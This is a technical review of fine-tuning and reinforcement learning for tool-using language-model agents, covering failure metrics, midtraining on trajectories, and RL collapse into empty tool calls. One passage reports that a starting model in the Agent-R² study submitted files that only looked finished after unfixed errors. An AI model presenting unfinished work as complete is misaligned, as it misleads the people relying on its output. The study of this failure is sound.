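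You can catch most of these mistakes before the full run by training the model on about 20 examples until it has memorized them, then giving it the same prompts through the deployment server, harness and parser. It should reproduce the calls and stop after each one. If it doesn't, the fault is almost certainly in the template, the mask or the parser, and more trajectories won't fix it.

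## What fine-tuning removes and what it leaves

If a model can reproduce its 20 training examples, the template, mask and parser work, but the model may still fail on new tasks. Few studies count each kind of failure before and after fine-tuning, and those that do mostly start from post-trained models. For base models, the evidence is mainly about how many tasks they solve.

### Base models

Qin and colleagues gave four base models the same light supervised fine-tuning, with 70,000 examples, and tested them on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

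| Base model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@3 before | Pass@3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38% | 19.60% | 12–18% | 31.8% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12% | 18.70% | 12–18% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 24.60% | 31–39% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23% | 37.47% | 43–50% | 53.2% |

The earlier pass@3 scores are ranges because Qin and colleagues published pass@2 and pass@4 for the base models, and pass@3 must lie between them.

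The two weakest models gained about 12 points on pass@1 and the other two about 3, but these figures probably understate the gain because the test conditions changed. The models were tested before SFT in ASAP, which gave them an easy text format, opening steps and hints, and after SFT in SWE-agent, presumably without that help. Without the opening steps, the base model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had solved 24% of a 100-task sample. SFT therefore seems to have replaced the help from the harness and added a little more, which is more useful to a developer than a 3-point gain alone.

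The uneven gains fit the idea that light SFT mostly teaches the tool-use loop. Yu and colleagues suspected that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had already seen a lot of agent-formatted text, which would have left it less to learn from SFT. This explanation is an inference, because Qin and colleagues report only task success for the fine-tuned models.

They do give more detail on two models that went through their developers' full post-training. The table shows percentages, mostly of runs.

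| Measure | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 34.23 | 49.40 | 37.70 | 74.00 |
| Valid edit to the source code | 69.99 | 79.41 | 62.12 | 96.34 |
| Valid new edit after a failed test | 31.80 | 63.78 | 28.28 | 57.27 |
| Explicit submission | 20.57 | 52.17 | 26.81 | 89.02 |
| Empty patch | 22.63 | 13.04 | 34.67 | 1.60 |

The protocols differed here too, so Qin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive. Full post-training usually also includes reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning alone may achieve less.

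Fine-tuning almost eliminated MiMo-V2.5's empty patches, which could account for about half of its improvement. The base model solved 58% of the tasks on which it produced a patch. If it had kept that success rate while leaving only 1.6% of patches empty, it would have solved 57% of all tasks, 19 points more than it did. This estimate is generous, because the runs with empty patches probably involved harder tasks. By the same calculation, having fewer empty patches accounts for only 4 points of Qwen's 15-point gain, so most of that gain came from better patches.

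Qwen is a strong model and had long post-training, but it still produced an empty patch in 13% of runs and made an explicit submission in only about half.

The two base models may need different training data. In 300 runs per model that were examined more closely, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base produced 128 patches that failed. Of these, 44 broke something that had worked and 19 didn't change the product's code. MiMo's patches were more accurate, but MiMo more often produced no patch. Qin and colleagues suggest giving Qwen examples of small, correct patches, and MiMo examples that move promptly from exploration to editing.

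In the original ReAct experiments, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller PaLM models on 3,000 trajectories. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned 8B model beat the 62B model prompted in any of four styles, and the fine-tuned 62B model likewise beat the 540B model. Fine-tuning on answers alone, or on reasoning without actions, worked much less well. Yao and colleagues think this is because it teaches a model to memorize facts, some of them false, whereas trajectories teach it to look facts up. Their method worked even though they also trained the models to predict the observations, which developers now normally mask.

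### Post-trained starting models

In 2023, Chen, Shu and colleagues extended this approach to other models in *FireAct*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and the chat or instruct versions of Llama 2 and CodeLlama, none of which is a base model. Fine-tuning on 500 GPT-4 trajectories raised Llama-2-7B's score on HotpotQA from 14.8% to 26.2%. But with only 100 or 200 trajectories, the Llama models couldn't even learn the ReAct format.

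That failure makes it more plausible that Goedel-Prover-V2, which needed only 100 trajectories, was recovering an old skill. But the prover was also a newer model, and its training repeated the trajectories many times, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Its main problem was badly formatted commands. The harness required one command per turn, in a block labeled "command". Sometimes the model put the command where the label belonged, so the harness had nothing to run. At other times it wrote several blocks in one turn.

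Golubev and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 7,249 other tasks and kept the 6,548 trajectories that passed the tests. They then trained the model on these for one pass, masking the turns that had caused formatting errors. Its score rose to 20.5%. Since the model had written all of the training data itself, the data can't have taught it much about fixing bugs. More likely, it learned to do consistently what it had done only sometimes. The researchers attribute the improvement to better interaction with the environment, but they report task success and not the number of formatting errors that remained.

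The clearest counts of missing calls come from Emanuilov's *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (2025). The starting models, which Emanuilov calls "base", were three sizes of BgGPT, a Bulgarian model that had already been instruction-tuned. Emanuilov fine-tuned them on 10,035 conversations and tested them on 120 cases, half of which needed a tool call.

Before fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 2.6 billion parameters, made no call in any of the 60 cases that needed one. After fine-tuning, it missed 12. The 9B model initially made 14 unneeded calls, apparently all in cases where the user had left out a required detail and the model should have asked for it. Fine-tuning removed all 14. The 27B model improved by 0.83 percentage points, or one case out of 120.

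None of the models wrote malformed JSON, before or after training. Before training, they often surrounded a call with explanations and invented results, while the fine-tuned models wrote only the call. For these models, training mostly improved the decision to call a tool and removed the extra text.

In *DeepTumorVQA*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about CT scans, using tools that outline an organ, measure it or look up a medical rule. The starting model, Meissa-4B, had already been trained to use tools on about 40,000 trajectories, according to *Meissa* (2026). It still got stuck in what *DeepTumorVQA* calls action loops on 18% of questions, using up all eight of its steps. After SFT on another 20,000 trajectories, this happened on 0.2%. Elsewhere *DeepTumorVQA* reports a drop from 23.2% to 0.3%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

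Accuracy rose from 46.0% to 63.8%. The tools in this test always returned correct values, so most of the remaining errors came from drawing the wrong conclusion.

This case is unusually favorable for fine-tuning because the benchmark has only 42 question types, each with a fixed sequence of tools, and the training trajectories follow the same sequences. A model can learn when to stop by learning 42 procedures, but most agents have no such list to learn from.

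### Wrong arguments

Wrong arguments were the most common error left in Emanuilov's fine-tuned models. In *DeepTumorVQA*, too, argument accuracy rose only from 0.80 to 0.85, while a score for choosing the right tools rose from 0.83 to 0.96. This makes sense because a call's format is the same in every training example, while its arguments depend on the task.

Training can also replace one kind of error with another. *Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs* (2026) compares two fine-tuned models, one with each task's earlier calls and results in its context and one without. The model with this history chose the wrong tool 12 times, compared with 102 for the other. However, its calls were malformed or missing 101 times, compared with 45. It was still more accurate overall. The comparison uses only one training run per model, and the model with the history also processed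 25% more tokens.

### Needless calls

Emanuilov's 2.6B model began making unneeded tool calls after fine-tuning. Before training, it correctly handled all 60 cases that needed no call, because it never called anything. Subtracting the published scores for the other kinds of case suggests that after training it got about four of the 20 general-knowledge questions wrong, presumably by making a call. The larger fine-tuned models made no unneeded calls. The training data probably helped, since about one conversation in six showed the model declining to use an unsuitable tool. Goedel-Prover-V2's recovery data had no such examples.

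*ToolVision* (2026), which trains a model to use tools for examining images, takes a similar precaution. Its tool trajectories come mainly from questions the starting model got wrong, and the researchers add a smaller set of direct answers so the model can still respond without a tool.

An unnecessary tool call is harder to detect in the middle of a long run. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) sorts calls into five groups: necessary, redundant, unrelated to the goal, made with the wrong tool, and returning evidence the model never used. It also reports the share of runs in which every call was necessary and the answer was correct.

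### Bad endings

A model can make nearly perfect tool calls and still not finish the task. In the experiment by Ouajdi and colleagues, fine-tuning with masked thoughts cut the 4B model's gap between attempted and successful calls from 6.1% to 0.23%, but the model still gave no final answer on about 40% of the test tasks. The 9B model's calls were reliable before training if it was allowed to reason first, so turning on a model's thinking mode is worth trying before SFT.

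In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning could make a model finish tasks less often even as it improved the quality of the work. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a post-trained model, on about 3,000 tasks solved by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks that each require a finished file, such as a report or a spreadsheet.

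| Stage | Tool steps per task | Steps with errors | Tasks completed | GDPval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.7 | 2.88 | 86.8% | 32.4% |
| After SFT | 39.0 | 16.3 | 78.2% | 45.3% |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning | 33.1 | 12.9 | 90.9% | 51.0% |

The starting model tended to stop early and submit something that only looked finished. After an unfixed error, it went straight on to write the file 55% of the time, and it almost never checked the result. SFT reduced the 55% to 16% and raised the share of files it checked to 92%.

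SFT didn't make the tool calls more reliable. About 43% of steps failed before training and 42% after. Like Claude, the trained model kept working after an error, but it was less able than Claude to solve the problem, so more of its runs ended with nothing to submit. The files it did finish were better. Assuming unfinished tasks scored zero, the average score for finished tasks rose from about 37% to 58%, although some of the increase may come from leaving the hardest tasks unfinished.

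Reinforcement learning then raised completion above its original level, but it has its own risks. Golubev and colleagues, who also used it after SFT, warn against discarding runs that exceed the context limit. In their experience, many of these runs are loops, and a model that is never penalized for looping may loop more often.

### Weak transfer to new formats

Fine-tuning carries over fairly well to new tasks that resemble the training tasks. Golubev and colleagues' model improved from about 15% to between 21% and 23% on two sets of more recent coding problems, in the same harness. In *FireAct*, GPT-3.5 trained on HotpotQA scored 44.0% on another set of questions with short factual answers, compared with 40.8% with prompting alone. The training hardly carried over to yes/no or multiple-choice questions.

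Trained models may have less trouble with new tools than with new formats. *Making Every Tool Call Count* reports that giving a trained model a zoom tool it hadn't used in training raised accuracy on every visual test and reduced the number of calls.

### An acceptance test

A single score can hide most of these problems. BgGPT's 2.6B model scored 50% on Emanuilov's test without making any tool calls, and *Agent-R²*'s overall score rose by 13 points while its completion rate fell by almost 9. An acceptance test should therefore report at least six numbers for both the starting model and the fine-tuned one.

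| Measure | What to count | Out of | How it misleads on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty outputs | Turns with no usable text | All turns | Zero for a model that answers everything in prose |
| Missing calls | Turns with text but no attempted call | Turns that needed a call | Zero for a model whose calls are all malformed |
| Valid-call rate | Calls that the harness can parse and execute | Attempted calls | High for a model that rarely attempts one |
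| Correct abstention | Cases with a direct answer, a refusal or a question to the user, as appropriate | Cases where no call was right | Perfect for a model that never calls |
| Proper endings | Runs that the model ended itself, after doing the required work | All runs | High for a model that does every step and draws the wrong conclusion |
| Task success | Tasks with a correct result | All tasks | Gives no hint of what went wrong |

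Wrong arguments deserve a line of their own wherever the test has a reference answer for them.

Two sets of cases are enough to produce these numbers. The first consists of short requests, for which Emanuilov's six types are a good template: one suitable tool, several tools of which one fits, several that might fit, irrelevant tools, no tools, and a request that lacks a required detail. The second consists of complete tasks in the harness that the product will use. Some of these tasks should involve tools and answer formats that weren't in the training data.

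Evaluations should include tools that fail on purpose. Chen, Shu and colleagues made their search tool return nothing half of the time. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5's score fell from 39.2% to 33.6%, while the prompted version's fell from 31.4% to 20.8%. The fine-tuned model may have coped better because its training trajectories included failed searches and GPT-4's responses to them.

The starting model and the fine-tuned model should run in the same harness with the same step limit and sampling settings. If the starting model can't run without opening steps or hints, both models should get that help, and the fine-tuned model should then run again without it. Both models should run first without constrained decoding, which would hide malformed calls, and then with the deployment settings. First attempts should be counted separately from retries.

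Longer tasks require lower error rates per turn. If a task takes $T$ turns and a share $s$ of runs should have no formatting failure, each turn must be formatted correctly with a probability of about $s^{1/T}$. For 20 turns and a target of 90%, that is 99.5%, or somewhat less if the harness can recover from errors.

Confirming such a low error rate takes many turns. If a model makes no errors in $n$ independent trials, its true error rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Twenty perfect cases are compatible with an error rate of nearly 14%, and showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 perfect turns. Turns from the same run tend to succeed or fail together, so turns spread over many tasks give better evidence.

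A bad result on one metric doesn't always require more SFT. If only the valid-call rate is too low, constrained decoding may be enough. If the model omits necessary calls or makes unnecessary ones, that suggests a problem with the mix of training examples, which may contain too few calls or too many. If the model takes many steps but doesn't finish the task, as in *Agent-R²*, more demonstrations of persistence could make the problem worse, and reinforcement learning on completed tasks is a better candidate.

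## Trajectories in pretraining, and reinforcement learning without fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on trajectories takes careful preparation, so a developer may hope to avoid it. The developer could instead include trajectories in the model's earlier training, so that the base model learns the loop, or go straight to reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Both approaches have worked in some experiments, but most of the evidence favors keeping an SFT stage.

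### How one model's tool use changed during pretraining

Qin and colleagues tested their own 30-billion-parameter model during pretraining. The second stage, which included questions, answers and instructions but no trajectories, raised the share of tool calls that were valid from 79.78% to 97.06%, but only 10.15% of runs solved their SWE-bench Verified task. The third stage introduced trajectories and lengthened the training context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the success rate rose to 27.30%.

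The second stage is evidence against the idea that malformed calls come from a lack of agent transcripts, but ASAP made the test easy by using a plain-text format and supplying the opening steps. The model might have needed transcripts if it had started from the task statement alone or had to write JSON.

The lack of trajectories better explains the failures that remained. After the third stage, the share of runs with a patch that could be applied rose from 36% to 64%, and command loops and abnormal endings became much less common.

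However, that stage added trajectories and lengthened the context at the same time. A coding run of up to 30 steps can easily exceed 8,000 tokens, so the earlier checkpoint had to work beyond its training length, using a technique that extends its position encoding. Such a model might lose track of earlier steps and repeat commands regardless of its training data. Two later stages extended the context to 128,000 and then 256,000 tokens but raised the success rate only to 30.65%. This shows that extending the context beyond 32,000 tokens helped little, but the first extension could still have helped a lot. Separating the two causes would require a run with the longer context and no trajectories.

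### Adding agent data before fine-tuning

Four projects between September 2025 and November 2026 added agent data before SFT, then gave the same SFT to models with and without that data. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built AgentFounder, a web research agent, at Alibaba. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) trains coding agents from Qwen2.5 base models. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, describe a midtraining recipe for NVIDIA's Nemotron models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that Yandex trained from scratch.

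| Model | Data added before SFT | SFT given to both versions | Score without → with the added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFounder, from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | About 300 billion tokens: synthetic plans and tool calls, reasoning, rewritten old trajectories | Three different sets | BrowseComp: 26.9 → 31.4, 28.6 → 39.9, 24.5 → 38.8 |
| daVinci-Dev, from Qwen2.5 base models | 73 billion tokens: reconstructed code changes and real agent runs | 18,500 successful runs | SWE-bench Verified: 53.0 → 56.1 (32B), 56.6 → 58.5 (72B) |
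| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (30B) | 500 billion tokens: mostly code changes and repositories, 10% trajectories | 100 billion tokens | SWE-bench Verified: 60.7 → 64.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (120B) | 280 billion tokens of the same mixture | 100 billion tokens | SWE-bench Verified: 72.9 → 74.3; DeepSWE: 11.7 → 15.7 |
| Alice AI (80B) | A final pretraining stage of reasoning and trajectories | The same brief SFT | SWE-bench Verified: 31.0 → 54.2 |

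The Alice AI result is by far the largest, but it measures the effect of the whole stage, much of which was mathematical and programming reasoning. The Yandex team also tried that stage without tool data. After the same SFT, the resulting model was well behind a Qwen base model on most agent benchmarks, and adding trajectories closed much of the gap. The report gives no figures for this comparison, which would isolate the effect of the trajectories. The team attributes a gain of roughly 3 points on BrowseComp-Plus to about a billion tokens of search trajectories. The whole stage added only 1.4 points on BFCL, the benchmark of everyday tool calls.

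Singhal and colleagues ran the clearest test of the trajectories' effect. They midtrained the smaller Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens, with and without trajectories, using the same long context. After full SFT, the model solved 59.7% of SWE-bench Verified with no midtraining, 60.5% with midtraining on code alone, and 63.5% with trajectories included. Trajectories made up about a tenth of the data but accounted for most of the gain. This makes it more likely that they also contributed to the jump in Qin and colleagues' third stage, although each Nemotron figure comes from a single training run.

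The trajectories helped even more in other harnesses. The same three models averaged 48.1%, 49.9% and 59.8% across six of them. Full midtraining added 3.8 points in OpenHands, the standard harness for these tests, and 19 points in Codex. Training on trajectories before fine-tuning may therefore repair one of the weaknesses that fine-tuning leaves, poor transfer to new formats. The trajectories came from more than ten harnesses, but Singhal and colleagues didn't compare them with trajectories from only one, so it isn't clear that the variety was responsible.

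Midtraining also made the fine-tuned model less likely to fill its entire context window. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, this happened in 91 of 2,193 runs without midtraining and in 13 after 500 billion tokens of it. The larger Nemotron model gained less consistently. It improved on DeepSWE and web research but dropped by one to two points on SWE-bench Pro and on a multilingual version of SWE-bench.

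The benefit of training data used before SFT depends a lot on the SFT that follows. In *daVinci-Dev*, training on code changes raised the 72B model's score by 8.4 points when the later SFT used a small public dataset, but by only 1.6 points when it used the team's own successful runs. AgentFounder's average gain across four benchmarks was about 6 points with each of its three SFT sets, but its gain on BrowseComp ranged from 4.5 to 14.3 points.

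More data before SFT isn't always better, either. With the first of those SFT sets, a version of AgentFounder trained on 50 billion tokens scored 35.5% on BrowseComp, while the full version scored 31.4%. Su and colleagues kept the cost of their data down by not running any tools. A language model wrote a plan and a first tool call for each synthetic question. For old trajectories, it wrote alternative actions at each step, and the training text presented the agent's original action as the choice.

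Tool results need masking in midtraining, just as they do in SFT. Singhal and colleagues tested this over 100 billion tokens. After identical SFT, the model midtrained with tool results masked solved 37.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.5% for the model that had also trained on them. A developer who adds raw transcripts to the corpus without masking could lose much of their value.

### Whether earlier data can replace the SFT stage

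*daVinci-Dev* also tested models that went straight from midtraining to coding tasks. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified they solved.

| Training from Qwen2.5 base models | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Midtraining on agent runs | 43.7 | 47.1 |
| Midtraining on agent runs and Python code changes | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| SFT only | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| The same midtraining on runs and Python changes, then SFT | 53.6 | 57.8 |

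The 72B model solved over half of the tasks without SFT, so a separate SFT stage isn't essential for a working agent. Skipping it did require midtraining on agent runs, since models midtrained only on code changes couldn't work as agents until after SFT.

These models still saw demonstrations, because the successful runs used for SFT were also in the midtraining data, where each appeared three times. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from trajectories during midtraining, but not whether it could manage without them.

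SFT alone, on successful runs containing 0.7 billion tokens, also beat the best midtraining mixture without SFT, which used 46.4 billion. For anyone starting from a released base model, fine-tuning on a few thousand good trajectories takes less compute and is probably the better choice.

A laboratory that trains its own models can shorten SFT by adding midtraining. After 280 billion tokens of midtraining and 33 billion of SFT, the larger Nemotron model scored 12.4% on DeepSWE and 72.1% on SWE-bench Verified, close to the 11.7% and 72.9% of the version with 100 billion tokens of SFT and no midtraining. The total amount of training was about three times as large, so midtraining saved SFT data but not computation. Singhal and colleagues describe midtraining as a complement to SFT, and they didn't test using the same number of tokens for more SFT. They also see an advantage in a short SFT stage,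 because a very long one can reduce what a model later gains from RL.

Developers who don't train their own base model can still choose one whose corpus included trajectories. Likelihood scores may not be a reliable way to identify such a model. Singhal and colleagues measured the probability a model gives to decisive actions, which Yu and colleagues had found to be a very accurate measure. It improved with midtraining but didn't track the results after SFT closely enough to guide their decisions, so they relied on short SFT runs. Later training of the chosen model should use the same format as the trajectories in its corpus. Yandex publishes Alice AI's chat template for this purpose.

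### Why reinforcement learning needs some early successes

SFT shows the model what a correct call looks like, but RL can only reinforce calls the model already makes. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task $G$ times and compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

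Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive $A_i$ and lowers that of attempts with a negative one. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, their rewards are equal, so the numerator of each $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in a group of $G$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^G$. With 16 attempts, a model that starts a tool call once in 100,000 tries would produce a call in about one group out of 6,000. A model that gets half of its turns right would complete a ten-turn task about once in 1,000 attempts, so fewer than 2% of groups would contain a success. If it got 80% of its turns right, 84% of groups would contain one. RL can therefore improve a somewhat unreliable model, but it barely helps one that rarely completes the loop.

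*Customer-Agent* (2026), which trains an agent to answer questions about long shopping histories, runs SFT before RL for this reason. It also gives a reward of −1 to any attempt without an executable call, and a bonus for further calls that run. A model can learn to call tools from such rewards before it has solved any task, but only if some attempts contain a working call, because otherwise every attempt scores −1 and the rewards are still equal.

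RL can also discourage tool use. In *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools* (2025), an agent trained by RL without SFT used its image tools less and less. The researchers suspect the agent could solve many of the tasks without the tools. They added an SFT stage on trajectories from GPT-4.1, so that the agent would first learn how tools could help.

### When training collapses into an empty call

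Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, report a more severe failure. They trained two post-trained models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on 300 multi-turn BFCL tasks. Early in RL training, the first model's tool calls and ordinary replies were well formed. Then stray tool-call tags appeared in its replies. Finally, it wrote almost nothing but an opening tool-call tag followed immediately by the end-of-turn token.

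The table gives average scores on held-out tasks, in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| RL | 0 | 1.5 |
| SFT | 16.75 | 20 |
| SFT, then RL | 17.25 | 0 |
| RL with hints in the prompt | 0 | 0.75 |
| RL alternating with SFT on failed tasks | 20 | 23.25 |
| The same, with written reflections on each attempt | 25.75 | 19.5 |

Running SFT first prevented the collapse in only one of the two models, and RL then improved that model by only half a point. Alternating SFT and RL worked for both models. Whenever all attempts at a task failed, the model was trained on the correct solution before RL continued. A single SFT stage may therefore not be enough, because later RL can undo what the model learned about format.

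The ability to call tools survived the collapse. On ACEBench, a different set of tool tasks, the first model scored 26% before RL and 24.75% after it in the benchmark's own call format. In Qwen's format, which was used in training, its score fell from 31.6% to zero. Hao and colleagues conclude that RL had made certain control tokens far too likely in that format. They don't fully explain why training would favor output that doesn't solve the task.

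SFT had the opposite effect on the same benchmark. The fine-tuned model still scored 24.1% in Qwen's format but fell to zero in the unfamiliar one. With so little training data, its tool use had apparently come to depend on one syntax. After either kind of training, testing the model in a second format can show whether a low score reflects lost skill or only trouble with the first format.

These models could already call tools, so their collapse is a separate problem from the lack of reward that a base model faces. They are also very small, and larger models may be more stable. Singhal and colleagues ran 20 steps of RL on their 30B model after SFT. Only 0.34% of its attempts had a format error such as a stray end token, compared with 0.03% when the model had been midtrained on agent data. The Yandex team also found RL steadier and more effective when pretraining had included agent data, but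 published no numbers. Twenty steps with one random seed can't rule out a collapse, but trajectories in earlier training may make one less likely.

### Examples in the prompt instead of SFT

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the lack of early successes in RL by putting a few worked examples of tool use in the prompt and gradually removing them during training. With the examples, the model makes enough successful calls to earn rewards, and training on those rewards teaches it to make such calls without examples. The method needs neither SFT nor a large set of labeled trajectories. The researchers report that, on question answering and reasoning tasks with web search and code execution, it outperforms methods that use supervised data.

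Hao and colleagues' experiment with hints looks similar but failed completely. They gave the model a description of how to solve the task during its attempts, then removed it when updating the weights. The model was therefore learning to produce, without a hint, text that it had written with one. Such text may be very unlikely without the hint, which can make training unstable. Withdrawing examples over many steps should make the change less abrupt. The two experiments also used different tasks, so this is only a possible explanation for their different results.

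The method is promising for base models because worked examples already help them use tools. But it can only work if the model sometimes succeeds when given the examples. It is also less practical for long coding tasks, where one complete example could take up much of the context.

Most research agents still use SFT before RL. *InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) started from the post-trained Qwen3-14B, which answered 1.0% of BrowseComp questions correctly. After SFT on trajectories from OpenAI's o3, it answered 4.7% correctly, and after RL, 15.3%. On WebWalkerQA, an easier test of web research, the scores were 22.9%, 41.5% and 52.7%. RL provided most of the gain on BrowseComp, while SFT provided most of it on WebWalkerQA. Because RL followed SFT, these scores don't show what RL would have achieved from the original model.

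SFT can also matter more than scores measured before RL would show, because it influences what the model tries during RL. *ASTER* (2026) compared SFT sets with different numbers of tool calls per trajectory, using a model that solves mathematics problems with tools. After training on short trajectories with few calls, the model tended to use tools only for brief checks, and RL had less room to improve it. A modest share of long trajectories with many calls led to sustained tool use and better results after RL. A developer who plans to use RL should therefore compare SFT sets by running a short stage of RL after training on each.

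### Choosing a starting point for reinforcement learning

A developer can test whether a model is ready for RL without SFT by running it 16 times on each of about 100 training tasks, in the format and harness planned for deployment, and counting the tasks with both successes and failures. At the start, the model can learn only from these tasks. Singhal and colleagues selected their RL tasks by the same rule.

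If almost every task fails all 16 times, the next step is to repeat the runs with two or three worked examples in the prompt. If many more tasks then produce mixed results, gradually withdrawing the examples is worth trying. If little changes, the model needs SFT, or easier tasks to begin with. A base model that has trained on many trajectories may produce mixed results without help. The 72B *daVinci-Dev* model, which solved over half of its tasks without SFT, would be a natural candidate for direct RL, but the project didn't include an RL stage.

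Once RL begins, the average reward can reveal trouble too late, so the developer should also track the share of turns in which an opening tool-call tag comes directly before an end token, and the number of stray tags in ordinary replies. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, stray tags appeared before the complete collapse. If either number rises, the safest response is to return to an earlier checkpoint and alternate RL with SFT on the tasks the model keeps failing.
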